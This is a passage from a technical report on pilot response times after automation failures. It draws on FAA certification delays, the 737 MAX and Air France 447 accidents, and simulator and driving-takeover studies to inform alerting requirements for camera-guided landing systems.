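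## How long pilots take to respond

Once the cockpit presents "STEER MANUALLY", the outcome depends on how quickly the pilot starts to steer. To account for this, test pilots in certification have long waited a fixed few seconds before starting a recovery. Experiments and two airliner accidents suggest that pilots can need much longer, particularly when they must work out what has failed.

### The delays that certification assumes

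Under the American rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25.1329*, an autopilot must not put hazardous loads on the aeroplane or cause hazardous deviations from its flight path, even after a malfunction. The rule assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time".

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), part of the AC 25.1329-1 series of guidance on this rule, defines a test for that phrase. Engineers introduce a failure in the most critical conditions, such as the worst combination of weight, speed and altitude. They then identify the recognition point, when a pilot who cannot see outside should realise that they need to act. The test pilot waits a fixed time after that point before starting to recover.

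| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring flight | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet (24 metres) | None |

The delay on approach is short because the FAA assumes that the pilot is monitoring the aeroplane carefully.

Pilots also need time to recognise a failure. For a hardover, which drives a control surface towards its limit at full speed, the FAA normally wants manufacturers to allow at least one second for recognition, and they have to justify a shorter time. The test pilot therefore waits at least four seconds after a hardover in cruise before starting to recover, and at least two seconds on approach.

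Gradual failures take longer to recognise. The FAA considers it reasonable to assume that a crew flying an ILS approach in changing wind will recognise the failure once the display shows a deviation of one dot. In cruise, the crew may not notice a sideways drift for a significant time.

A network that gradually misplaces the runway would cause this slower kind of failure. If the cockpit display uses the same camera-based position as the autopilot to calculate deviation, it will show the aircraft on course throughout. Without an alert, the pilot may never reach the recognition point.

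Pilot response time starts with the alert, so it has to include recognition as well as the delay after it. The FAA allows an alert to provide the recognition, but the pilot still needs time to hear and understand the alert. In the voice message proposed earlier, the words "steer manually" last about 0.7 seconds. If an engineer used the one-second approach delay as the required pilot response time, only 0.3 seconds would remain for understanding the instruction and moving the controls.

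Little evidence supports the delays. In an earlier circular in the same series, the FAA called three seconds and one second reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. That argument includes no measurements of what pilots actually do.

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, looked for the origin of the same two delays in the rules for small aeroplanes. A 1983 legal article had found no studies supporting them. The FAA's small-aeroplane office suggested that the delays came from tests of airline pilots at an American air force base in the 1960s.

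The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) is the current edition of the circular. The table above follows the original 2014 text, so a manufacturer should check the delays in the current edition.

### How the assumptions failed in the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail surface, or stabiliser, to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds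 later.

After two fatal accidents, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had classified this failure as major in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, oppose it with the normal controls and immediately trim away the extra force. It also assumed that, if the stabiliser kept moving, they would carry out the memorised runaway-stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches. FAA requirements and guidance supported these assumptions.

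Boeing also had pilots assess the failure in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the control column get heavier. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the failure, so the pilots didn't get the other alerts that reading would trigger.

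On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with those on the other side. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew reversed the movement with the trim switches, but about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

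The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but they only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

This crew acted more than 20 times, and each action would count as a response in a timing test. None of them solved the problem, because the trim switches reversed each movement but did not stop MCAS from starting another.

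A different crew had the same false reading and shaking column on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several trim movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain turned the trim off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned. They finished the flight with manual trim.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The control column shook, the instruments disagreed and the crew received a general caution alert. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain made his first trim input about three seconds after it stopped, roughly 12 seconds after the movement began, and reversed only part of the movement.

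After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the electric trim was on again. MCAS activated five seconds later and the nose went down. All 157 people on board died.

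The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying the accident "crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It also criticised the FAA's guidance for letting manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, without giving clear direction on multiple alerts.

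A manufacturer of a camera-guided landing system could easily repeat the mistake. An electrical fault might disable the cameras, one of the cockpit displays and part of the braking system. If the manufacturer has only measured how quickly pilots respond to "STEER MANUALLY" on its own, it can't reliably predict how quickly they would respond with the other alerts sounding too. It should measure the response time in tests of the underlying faults, with every alert that each fault would cause.

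### What Congress and the FAA changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider safety assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for every alert the crew might face. It also wanted the FAA to inform foreign regulators, develop better methods of validating such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require that those systems be installed.

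Congress acted on some of the same concerns in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act required the FAA to make manufacturers that significantly change an existing airliner design assess the effects of failures using realistic pilot response times. It also set a date after which new airliners would need an alerting system that helps the crew prioritise their actions. In 2022 Congress exempted designs already awaiting approval from this requirement and required other safety improvements to the 737 MAX.

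The FAA's 2024 guidance on documenting and validating such assumptions would make it harder to get approval for an assessment like the one for MCAS. But Congress did not define "realistic" in seconds, and the guidance leaves the judgement to specialists. Two manufacturers could therefore assume different response times for similar alerts, and a reviewer would have to ask each for its evidence.

### Times measured in a flight simulator

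Beringer and Harris ran two experiments to compare pilots' response times with the certification delays. They used a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a single-engine light aircraft, at an FAA research institute in Oklahoma City. Twenty-nine pilots took part in the first experiment and 24 in the second, including some from the first. All had instrument ratings and experience with autopilots. The researchers told them the study was about using autopilots in routine flying, then introduced four failures, spaced 13 to 15 minutes apart in the first experiment.

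The table shows the times in seconds from the start of each failure.

| Failure | Response measured | Median | Mean | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second | First response | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Same failure | Autopilot disconnected | 3.1 | 7.3 | 42.8 |
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 6 degrees a second | Autopilot disconnected | 8.5 | 16.5 | 107.1 |
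| Trim runs nose-up, with a warning light and tone | First action | 6.9 | 10.5 | 39.2 |
| Trim runs nose-down, with a light and, for half the pilots, a tone | Trim circuit breaker pulled | 16.1 | 36.4 | 160.0 |
| Nose slowly drifts down | First response | 12.5 | 16.6 | 73.7 |
| Attitude indicator slowly drifts and the autopilot follows it | First diagnosis | 34.8 | 48.8 | 263.0 |

The certification delays match pilots' response times best for the fastest roll. In cruise they allow four seconds in total, and the median pilot responded in just over three. But giving 80% of the pilots time to disconnect the autopilot would have required five seconds. That is too long, because an aircraft rolling at 15 degrees a second passes the 60-degree bank limit after four seconds. Most pilots stayed within the limit because they had already started to oppose the roll by hand.

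The nose-up trim failure is more relevant to an alerting requirement because it came with an immediate light and tone, although two pilots never heard the tone. Of the 25 pilots with usable results, 24 took more than three seconds to respond. Only three made the best response, which was to hold down the disconnect switch and then pull the circuit breaker.

When the trim ran nose-down instead, pilots took a median of 6.1 seconds to make their first action and 16.1 seconds to pull the circuit breaker. The researchers froze the simulator in 13 of the 24 flights because the aircraft was about to hit the ground or was flying too fast. Seven of those 13 pilots had the warning tone and six did not. The groups were too small for a statistical test, but the tone had no obvious benefit.

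The results also cast doubt on the shorter delay for approaches. In the first experiment, half the pilots had the trim failure on an ILS approach and half while climbing. Beringer and Harris found no significant difference between the two groups' average response times and suggested that the FAA consider using the same delay for approaches and climbs. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference, but the results don't support cutting the delay from three seconds to one.

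Some of the slow responses were deliberate. In the first experiment, many pilots kept the autopilot on and overpowered it while they tried to diagnose the fault. When the aircraft rolled at 6 degrees a second, 18 pilots disconnected the autopilot as their first action, after an average of 5.9 seconds. Ten overpowered it first and took an average of 26.3 seconds to disconnect it. For one of the slower failures, pilots with more recent instruction took longer, partly because more of them overpowered the autopilot. An alert that states what action to take could save much of this time, provided pilots trust it.

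Beringer and Harris concluded that the existing delays were adequate for failures that cause strong acceleration and have a simple remedy. They recommended longer delays for subtle failures, and more autopilots that detect their own faults and either disconnect or alert the pilot.

These times can't be used directly in a requirement for an airliner. The participants flew a simulated light aircraft with no second pilot to notice a problem, and the simulator did not move. Most of the failures came without an alert, so those times include the period before the pilot knew something was wrong. An airline crew with a clear warning might well respond faster. But the three-second median was for a roll of 15 degrees a second, which is an obvious cue. That median may be optimistic for a runway guidance failure in fog, because an autopilot holding the runway heading would give the pilot almost no cue.

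No published experiment appears to have timed airline pilots taking over from a neural network during a landing. The studies of camera-based landing discussed earlier tested networks and monitors, without pilots. Until somebody runs one, a manufacturer has to measure how long pilots take to respond to its own alert.

### What drivers can tell us about pilots

Researchers have studied takeovers from automated cars far more often than takeovers in aircraft. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, most of them in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds.

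Mean response times for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown. Drivers in one of the fastest experiments had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and they took less than a second. People respond partly according to how much time they think they have, so a response time from a relaxed test may not apply to an emergency, or vice versa.

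Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert instead of no alert | 0.58 seconds faster |
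| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

Newer reviews sometimes disagree with these figures. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and attributes a 64.7% reduction in takeover time to alerts, a much larger effect than 0.58 seconds would be on a typical mean takeover time. It also links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower ones. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a review of 42 papers, classifies drivers' other activities by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. A manufacturer could use the same categories to describe what its test pilots are doing when the alert starts.

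Some of the findings should carry over to pilots. A pilot holding a checklist has to put it down, much like a driver with a phone, and a sound can reach a pilot who is looking away from the display. Practice also speeds up responses, so if each pilot experiences the same failure several times in one test session, the average response time will probably be shorter than in service, where a pilot may be facing the failure for the first time. The benefit of practice may not last, since the pilots who returned for Beringer and Harris's second experiment after nine months did no better than the newcomers.

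The drivers' exact response times do not apply to pilots. Many of the drivers were free to read or watch films, while an airline pilot is supposed to monitor the autopilot and trains for failures. But a driver usually only has to brake or steer, and can often see why through the windscreen. A pilot may have to work out which system has failed before acting, and cannot stop in mid-air. The landing roll is the closest match to driving, since the pilot is steering along a runway, but at much higher speed and perhaps in fog.

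United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, allows far more time than the aviation delays. These systems drive the car while the driver does something else. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins bringing the car to a safe stop.

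The car has to keep driving for the ten seconds while it waits for the driver to respond. The figure doesn't imply that drivers need ten seconds or that all of them will respond within ten. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the automation, the system may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately, because it may no longer be able to drive safely for that long. An aircraft could give its pilots a similar ten seconds only if a fallback could steer without the failed network.

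### Why an average response time misleads

If a manufacturer tests its alert and finds a mean pilot response time of 3.4 seconds, the design should allow more than 3.4 seconds, because many pilots would take longer. Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side, since they can't fall below zero but a confused pilot can take a minute.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a common way to describe this. If the median is M and the standard deviation of the logarithms is s, then

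time by which a given share of pilots have responded = M × e^(z × s)

where z is 0 for half of the pilots, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. The following example is illustrative, with a median of 3 seconds and s equal to 0.5.

| Share of pilots who have responded | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 3.0 seconds |
| 60% (the mean) | 3.4 seconds |
| 95% | 6.8 seconds |
| 99% | 9.6 seconds |

If the design allowed only the mean response time, 40% of pilots would respond too late. To give 99% of them enough time, it would have to allow nearly three times the mean.

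The spread in this example is realistic for drivers. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% above the median, and in the example it is 13% above. Many individual drivers are therefore slower than their average of 2.72 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about this analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving* and add that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also note that the analysis covered how long drivers took, not how well they then drove.

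Pilots' response times can vary much more when the failure is confusing. For the nose-up trim failure, the mean of 10.5 seconds was 52% above the median of 6.9. If those times followed a log-normal distribution, s would be about 0.9, and 95% of pilots would have acted within about 31 seconds. This is a rough estimate from 25 people, but the slowest pilot in the experiment took 39 seconds.

Small experiments also tend to miss the slowest pilots. With 24 participants, there is a 79% chance that none will be slower than the 99th percentile, so even the slowest time in the test may be too short to use as a limit. An assumption such as "the pilot responds within 3 seconds" should therefore specify the share of pilots it covers, who the pilots were, what they were doing and which other alerts were present.

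## Why pilots miss alerts or take over badly

The trim failures that Beringer and Harris studied showed that an alert does not guarantee a good response. A pilot may be too busy to notice the alert, have stopped watching a system that has always worked, doubt an alarm that has often been wrong, or be too surprised to recall a familiar procedure. Alerting the pilot a second earlier does little to solve any of these problems.

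### Sounds that busy pilots don't hear

Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice a clearly audible sound because attention is on something else. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (Dehais and colleagues, 2014) describes a test for it with 28 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. Each pilot made two landings in a simulator, and an alert sounded during both. In one landing the pilot also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous close to the ground. All 28 noticed the alert in the calm landing, but 11 (39%) did not report it or react to it appropriately in the windshear landing.

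The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The measure may also combine two behaviours, since a pilot who heard the alert but decided to deal with the windshear first could look much like one who heard nothing. The alert was also only a sound, whereas a cockpit warning must reach at least two senses. Pilots would probably miss a warning less often if it also put red text in front of them, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

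Researchers disagree about why people miss such sounds. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes two older explanations. One is that false alarms teach pilots to mistrust the alert. The other is that a harsh sound raises their stress, and many pilots silence it before thinking about what it means. Neither fully explains why pilots miss warnings in accidents and simulators, so attention has become a third explanation.

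Pilots may miss an auditory alarm because their attention is limited in general or because vision directly dominates hearing. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, a study that recorded the brain activity of 13 pilots in a moving simulator, contrasts these two explanations. The difference matters to designers because a vibration might get through where a louder sound would not if vision suppresses hearing, whereas every kind of alert competes for the same attention if the limit is general.

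Laboratory results on workload also conflict. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task, but only seven did during a harder one. Another team later found no such effect in four experiments. But the people in those experiments were busy listening, while a pilot who is landing is mostly busy looking, so the four experiments are only weak evidence against the simulator result.

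Airlines probably can't solve the problem by choosing different pilots. *Does working memory capacity predict cross modally induced failures of awareness* (2015) found that neither working memory (the amount of information a person can keep in mind) nor skill at the main task predicted who would notice an unexpected stimulus. This weakens the case for the approach in *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, which combines memory training with electrical brain stimulation because people with more working memory are expected to detect more alarms.

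The number of different alert sounds may also affect how pilots react. *Busy and confused?*, an experiment with 60 participants, varied mental load and the number of tones because earlier evidence suggested that each can prevent a proper reaction. A manufacturer that gives every neural network its own tone could therefore make existing alerts harder to notice.

### Relying on automation that usually works

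Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability justifies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Their participants did several flight-related tasks by hand while an automated system monitored for faults, and they had to notice when the system missed one. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability.

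When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So the participants who missed failures while doing other tasks were able to see them, but had moved their attention to work that seemed to need it more. That is reasonable as long as the automation works, and a pilot on approach has the same incentive to do it because of radio calls and checklists.

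Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). The paper links complacency to automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from an automated aid or fail to act because the aid gave no alert. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A safety assessment therefore shouldn't assume that a second pilot will catch whatever the first one misses.

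Complacency is still a problem when pilots get alerts, though it should be a smaller one because the alert saves them from having to discover the failure. A pilot who has not been following the approach still has to work out where the aircraft is and what it is doing before taking over, and some failures trigger no alert.

The problem seems to grow with the amount of work the automation does. Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation and calculated rank correlations, where +1 means more automation always went with a better result and −1 means it always went with a worse one. More automation tended to go with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It also tended to go with less awareness of the situation (−0.29).

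Manual performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation with manual performance was −0.90 in experiments that included this change, but there were only two of them. If the finding is right, the same runway network should leave the pilot less ready to take over when an autopilot follows the position it gives than when a display shows that position, because the autopilot takes the steering decision away from the pilot.

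Jamieson and Skraaning question whether experiments like these can predict performance in complex work, because complex systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple ones. The objection has some force, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. It justifies testing pilots in a realistic cockpit rather than assuming that they will cope.

Studies of partly automated cars are also inconclusive. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings overall as mixed.

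### Doubting an alarm that is often wrong

False alarms have the opposite effect to complacency, making the operator check too much and respond late to real alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured this delay with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its permitted range. For three of the four groups, a synthesised voice announced these faults with varying accuracy. Each student did 80 half-minute trials, half of which contained a fault.

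| Alarm | Share of alarms that were real | Average response time when a real alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.41 s |
| Missed 32 of 40 faults, no false alarms | 100% | 0.37 s |
| Caught all 40 faults, 32 false alarms | 56% | 1.69 s |
| No alarm | n/a | 0.91 s (on the same kind of trial) |

Students whose alarm was often false took four times as long to answer as those with a perfect alarm, and were slower than students with no alarm. They still reported a fault after 93% of the real alarms and accepted only 35% of the false ones, so they had not simply stopped listening. Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before they answered.

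Students who got false alarms also tracked the target worse than those with a perfect alarm, even before anything had sounded. An alarm that missed faults did not delay responses when it did sound. Taken alone, this experiment favors a monitor that stays silent too often over one that sounds too often, but a student who missed a fault lost at most some bonus pay, whereas a missed failure during landing could be catastrophic.

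The result is hard to extrapolate to an aircraft. The students met a fault about once a minute, and more than half of their alarms were real. The fairly good network monitor in the earlier example gave about 40 false alerts for each real one. Pilots might trust such an alert much less than the students trusted theirs, but they would hear it so rarely that the distrust might take years to develop.

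Evidence from real operations is more reassuring. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded.

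Controllers could do that because they were watching the same traffic on their screens and could judge the conflict themselves. The finding should also apply to a pilot who can see the runway, but it is much weaker support for a system that pilots use because they cannot see the runway.

### Surprise

Startle and surprise often occur together, but they are different reactions. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and it can build up without startle if the event is slow. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains the delay that surprise causes in terms of frames. A frame is the mental picture that a person uses to interpret events, and it also makes the relevant procedures easy to recall.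 A pilot whose frame is wrong has to replace it before the right procedure comes to mind, which takes mental effort when the pilot has little to spare.

Landman and colleagues put 20 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 7,000 flying hours, through the same stall twice. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The pilots had just practised this. On one run, they knew the stall was coming. On the other, they believed that a different experiment, on disorientation, had begun, and just as the stall started, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. Half of the pilots had the expected stall first. The table shows how many of the 20 carried out each recovery step as taught.

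| Recovery step | Stall expected | Stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

No pilot did better when surprised. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Pilots probably spent some of that extra time looking up from the sickness scale, and Landman and colleagues warn against attributing all of it to surprise. The combined figure may still be useful for an alerting requirement, because pilots will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a real failure occurs, and the participants said the distraction was realistic.

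The 4.1 seconds could also be too short for that purpose, because it runs to the first significant input of any kind, while pilot response time runs to the first correct one. Most of the surprised pilots did not begin the recovery correctly. Every pilot still recovered, and the average loss of height rose only from 460 to 516 metres. That difference is tolerable at cruising altitude, but an aircraft at 300 metres would not have enough height for a similar recovery.

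In an earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), pilots faced abnormal events both in the form familiar from training and unexpectedly, and they responded more slowly to the unexpected ones. Landman and colleagues point out that the experiment did not check whether the pilots were surprised. In their own experiment, pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in one condition and 1.4 in the other. Anxiety hardly differed between the conditions, however, so their experiment provides little evidence about the fear that a real emergency might add.

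### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres) with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, which immediately set off an alert. One of the copilots took the controls within a couple of seconds. Both the alert and his reaction would have been fast enough to pass any test that measured only speed.

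The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but the three men did not work out what was wrong. The pilot flying kept the nose up for most of the descent, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first alert, killing everyone on board.

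The aircraft could still fly normally throughout. The false speeds lasted about a minute at most, and the crew would have been safe if they had kept pitch and thrust roughly constant. The table compares the information in the alerts with what the crew needed to know.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the alerts told the crew | What the crew needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The autopilot is off | The airspeed readings are wrong; hold the present attitude and thrust |
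| First half-minute | The automatic thrust is off; the flight controls have lost some protections; two brief stall warnings | The aircraft is climbing too steeply and losing speed |
| From 46 seconds | Stall, repeated for 54 seconds | Lower the nose and keep it down |
| From about 1 minute 40 seconds | Nothing about the stall for much of the time | The aircraft is still stalled |

The crew received a list of consequences but no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, so they had to infer the cause. An "AI FAIL" message, or an autopilot disconnect with no explanation after the cameras had failed, would leave a pilot in a similar position.

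The stall warning then became misleading. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, at which point the warning computer rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but the crew could have thought it caused the stall. A network monitor would have the same fault if it cancelled its alert when its inputs became invalid.

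French investigators could not establish why the copilots did not respond to the stall warning, but they suggested several possible reasons. The copilots had little experience of stall warnings, and the first two warnings were so brief that they may have seemed false. The crew may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The steering cues on the displays disappeared and came back, and at times they may have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose. The copilots may also have been too absorbed in other tasks to hear the warning, which is called inattentional deafness. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the recordings don't show which are.

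Neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed only at lower altitudes, where the right attitude and thrust are different. Training for a failure of camera guidance could leave a similar gap if it covered the approach but not the runway.

### What a neural network adds

With no takeover experiments on a failing network to draw on, the best guide to what one would add is research on other equipment.

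The closest evidence comes from one simulator test of an error with no obvious sign. Twenty airline pilots took off in an aircraft whose airspeed indicator began to lose one knot every second while the true speed stayed normal, and they received no alert. Those who found the fault took about two minutes on average, even though they could have compared the reading with attitude, climb and ground speed. One pilot never found it. This is good but indirect evidence that a slowly drifting runway position should be at least as hard to diagnose, since a pilot in fog has fewer readings to compare.

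Failures that come and go are harder to judge. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people watched automation more closely when its reliability visibly varied, so a network that was poor on every rainy approach might keep its pilots alert. A network that erred for half a second a month would not, nor would one whose monitor hid short failures from the crew. No one has tested how pilots respond to guidance that fails, recovers and fails again within a single landing. An alert that behaves this way can mislead pilots, as the stall warning on Air France 447 did, but we can't tell from one accident how often this would happen.

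Pilots also can't see what caused a network's error. After a bird strike, the crew know why an engine stopped and can judge whether the other one is at risk. But if a network misreads a clear image of a runway, the maintenance log may record only that the cameras disagreed. Pilots might stop trusting the system after one such event, or might decide it was a one-off and trust the system as before. The experiments on false alarms don't predict which, because the students in them could check the gauge to see whether the alarm was correct.

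Lack of practice is the best-supported concern. A good network would rarely fail in service, so pilots would have to get nearly all their experience of its failures in a simulator. In the surprise experiments, trained pilots performed worse when a familiar problem appeared in an unfamiliar way. The same would probably happen with network failures, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### Training and its limits

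Training with varied, unannounced failures has the strongest result of any remedy. Researchers gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it in the same form. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the timing and side of the failure, as well as the wind, changed from run to run.

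Both groups then faced a new combination of failures, in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway. Only two of the others did, and four lost control in the air. This is a large difference for half an hour of practice, but the groups were small. The test also came straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

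The varied training improved how well pilots flew after they recognised the engine failure, but it did not help them recognise it sooner. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds on average to name it. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that varied training will shorten the pilot response time in its safety assessment, even if it makes a successful takeover much more likely.

In the same experiment, the pilots with varied training were not significantly faster at finding an unrelated fault, the faulty airspeed indicator. Variety helped them apply what they had practised, so an airline would have to include failures of the camera guidance itself in its training. Its pilots should practise handling sudden losses and slow drifts, on the approach and on the runway, without knowing in advance which session will contain a failure.

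Hearing an alert in training may also make it easier to notice later. In the experiment by Dehais and colleagues, 11 pilots missed the alert in windshear, and only three of them had already heard it in the calm landing. If half of the 28 pilots flew the calm landing first, three of the 14 who had heard the alert missed it, compared with eight of the 14 who had not. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Playing the alert in a simulator costs very little, and an airline could reasonably do it without waiting for a better experiment.

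American and European regulators have added startle and surprise to the training for recovering from unusual flight attitudes. Airlines also teach short routines to help pilots manage the shock before they start solving the problem. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots about one such method in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. In *Recovery from startle and surprise* (2025), the same group surveyed pilots who had used one in service. Interviews and surveys can show whether pilots find a method useful, but they cannot measure how many seconds it takes or saves.

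A pilot on the runway may not have time for a startle routine. If the aircraft is drifting towards the grass, the pilot has to steer first. The routine is better suited to the minute after a go-around, when the aircraft is climbing safely and the crew have to decide whether to trust the cameras for a second landing attempt.

Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that airline pilots kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well. Thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument, were more fragile and seemed to depend on how actively the pilots followed the flight while the automation was on. The usual recommendation for pilots who depend on automation, to fly by hand more often, may therefore address the wrong skill. Taking over from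 a failed network requires both handling and thinking skills. A pilot who steers well can still respond late if it takes ten seconds to realise that the cameras, not the wind, are causing the aircraft to drift off the centre line.

That is a reason to keep the pilot involved during the automated landing itself. One proposal is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between the pilot and the machine during a flight. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, present it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. In clear weather, a runway guidance system could show the correct path and let the pilot steer, so that pilots regularly compare the guidance with the real runway.

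It could not do this in thick fog, when a takeover would be hardest. A pilot could still follow the landing with hands and feet on the controls and call out the heading and speed. No experiment has measured how much time this would save with camera guidance, and it would leave the pilot less attention for everything else.

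## Setting the number of seconds, and what to do when none is short enough

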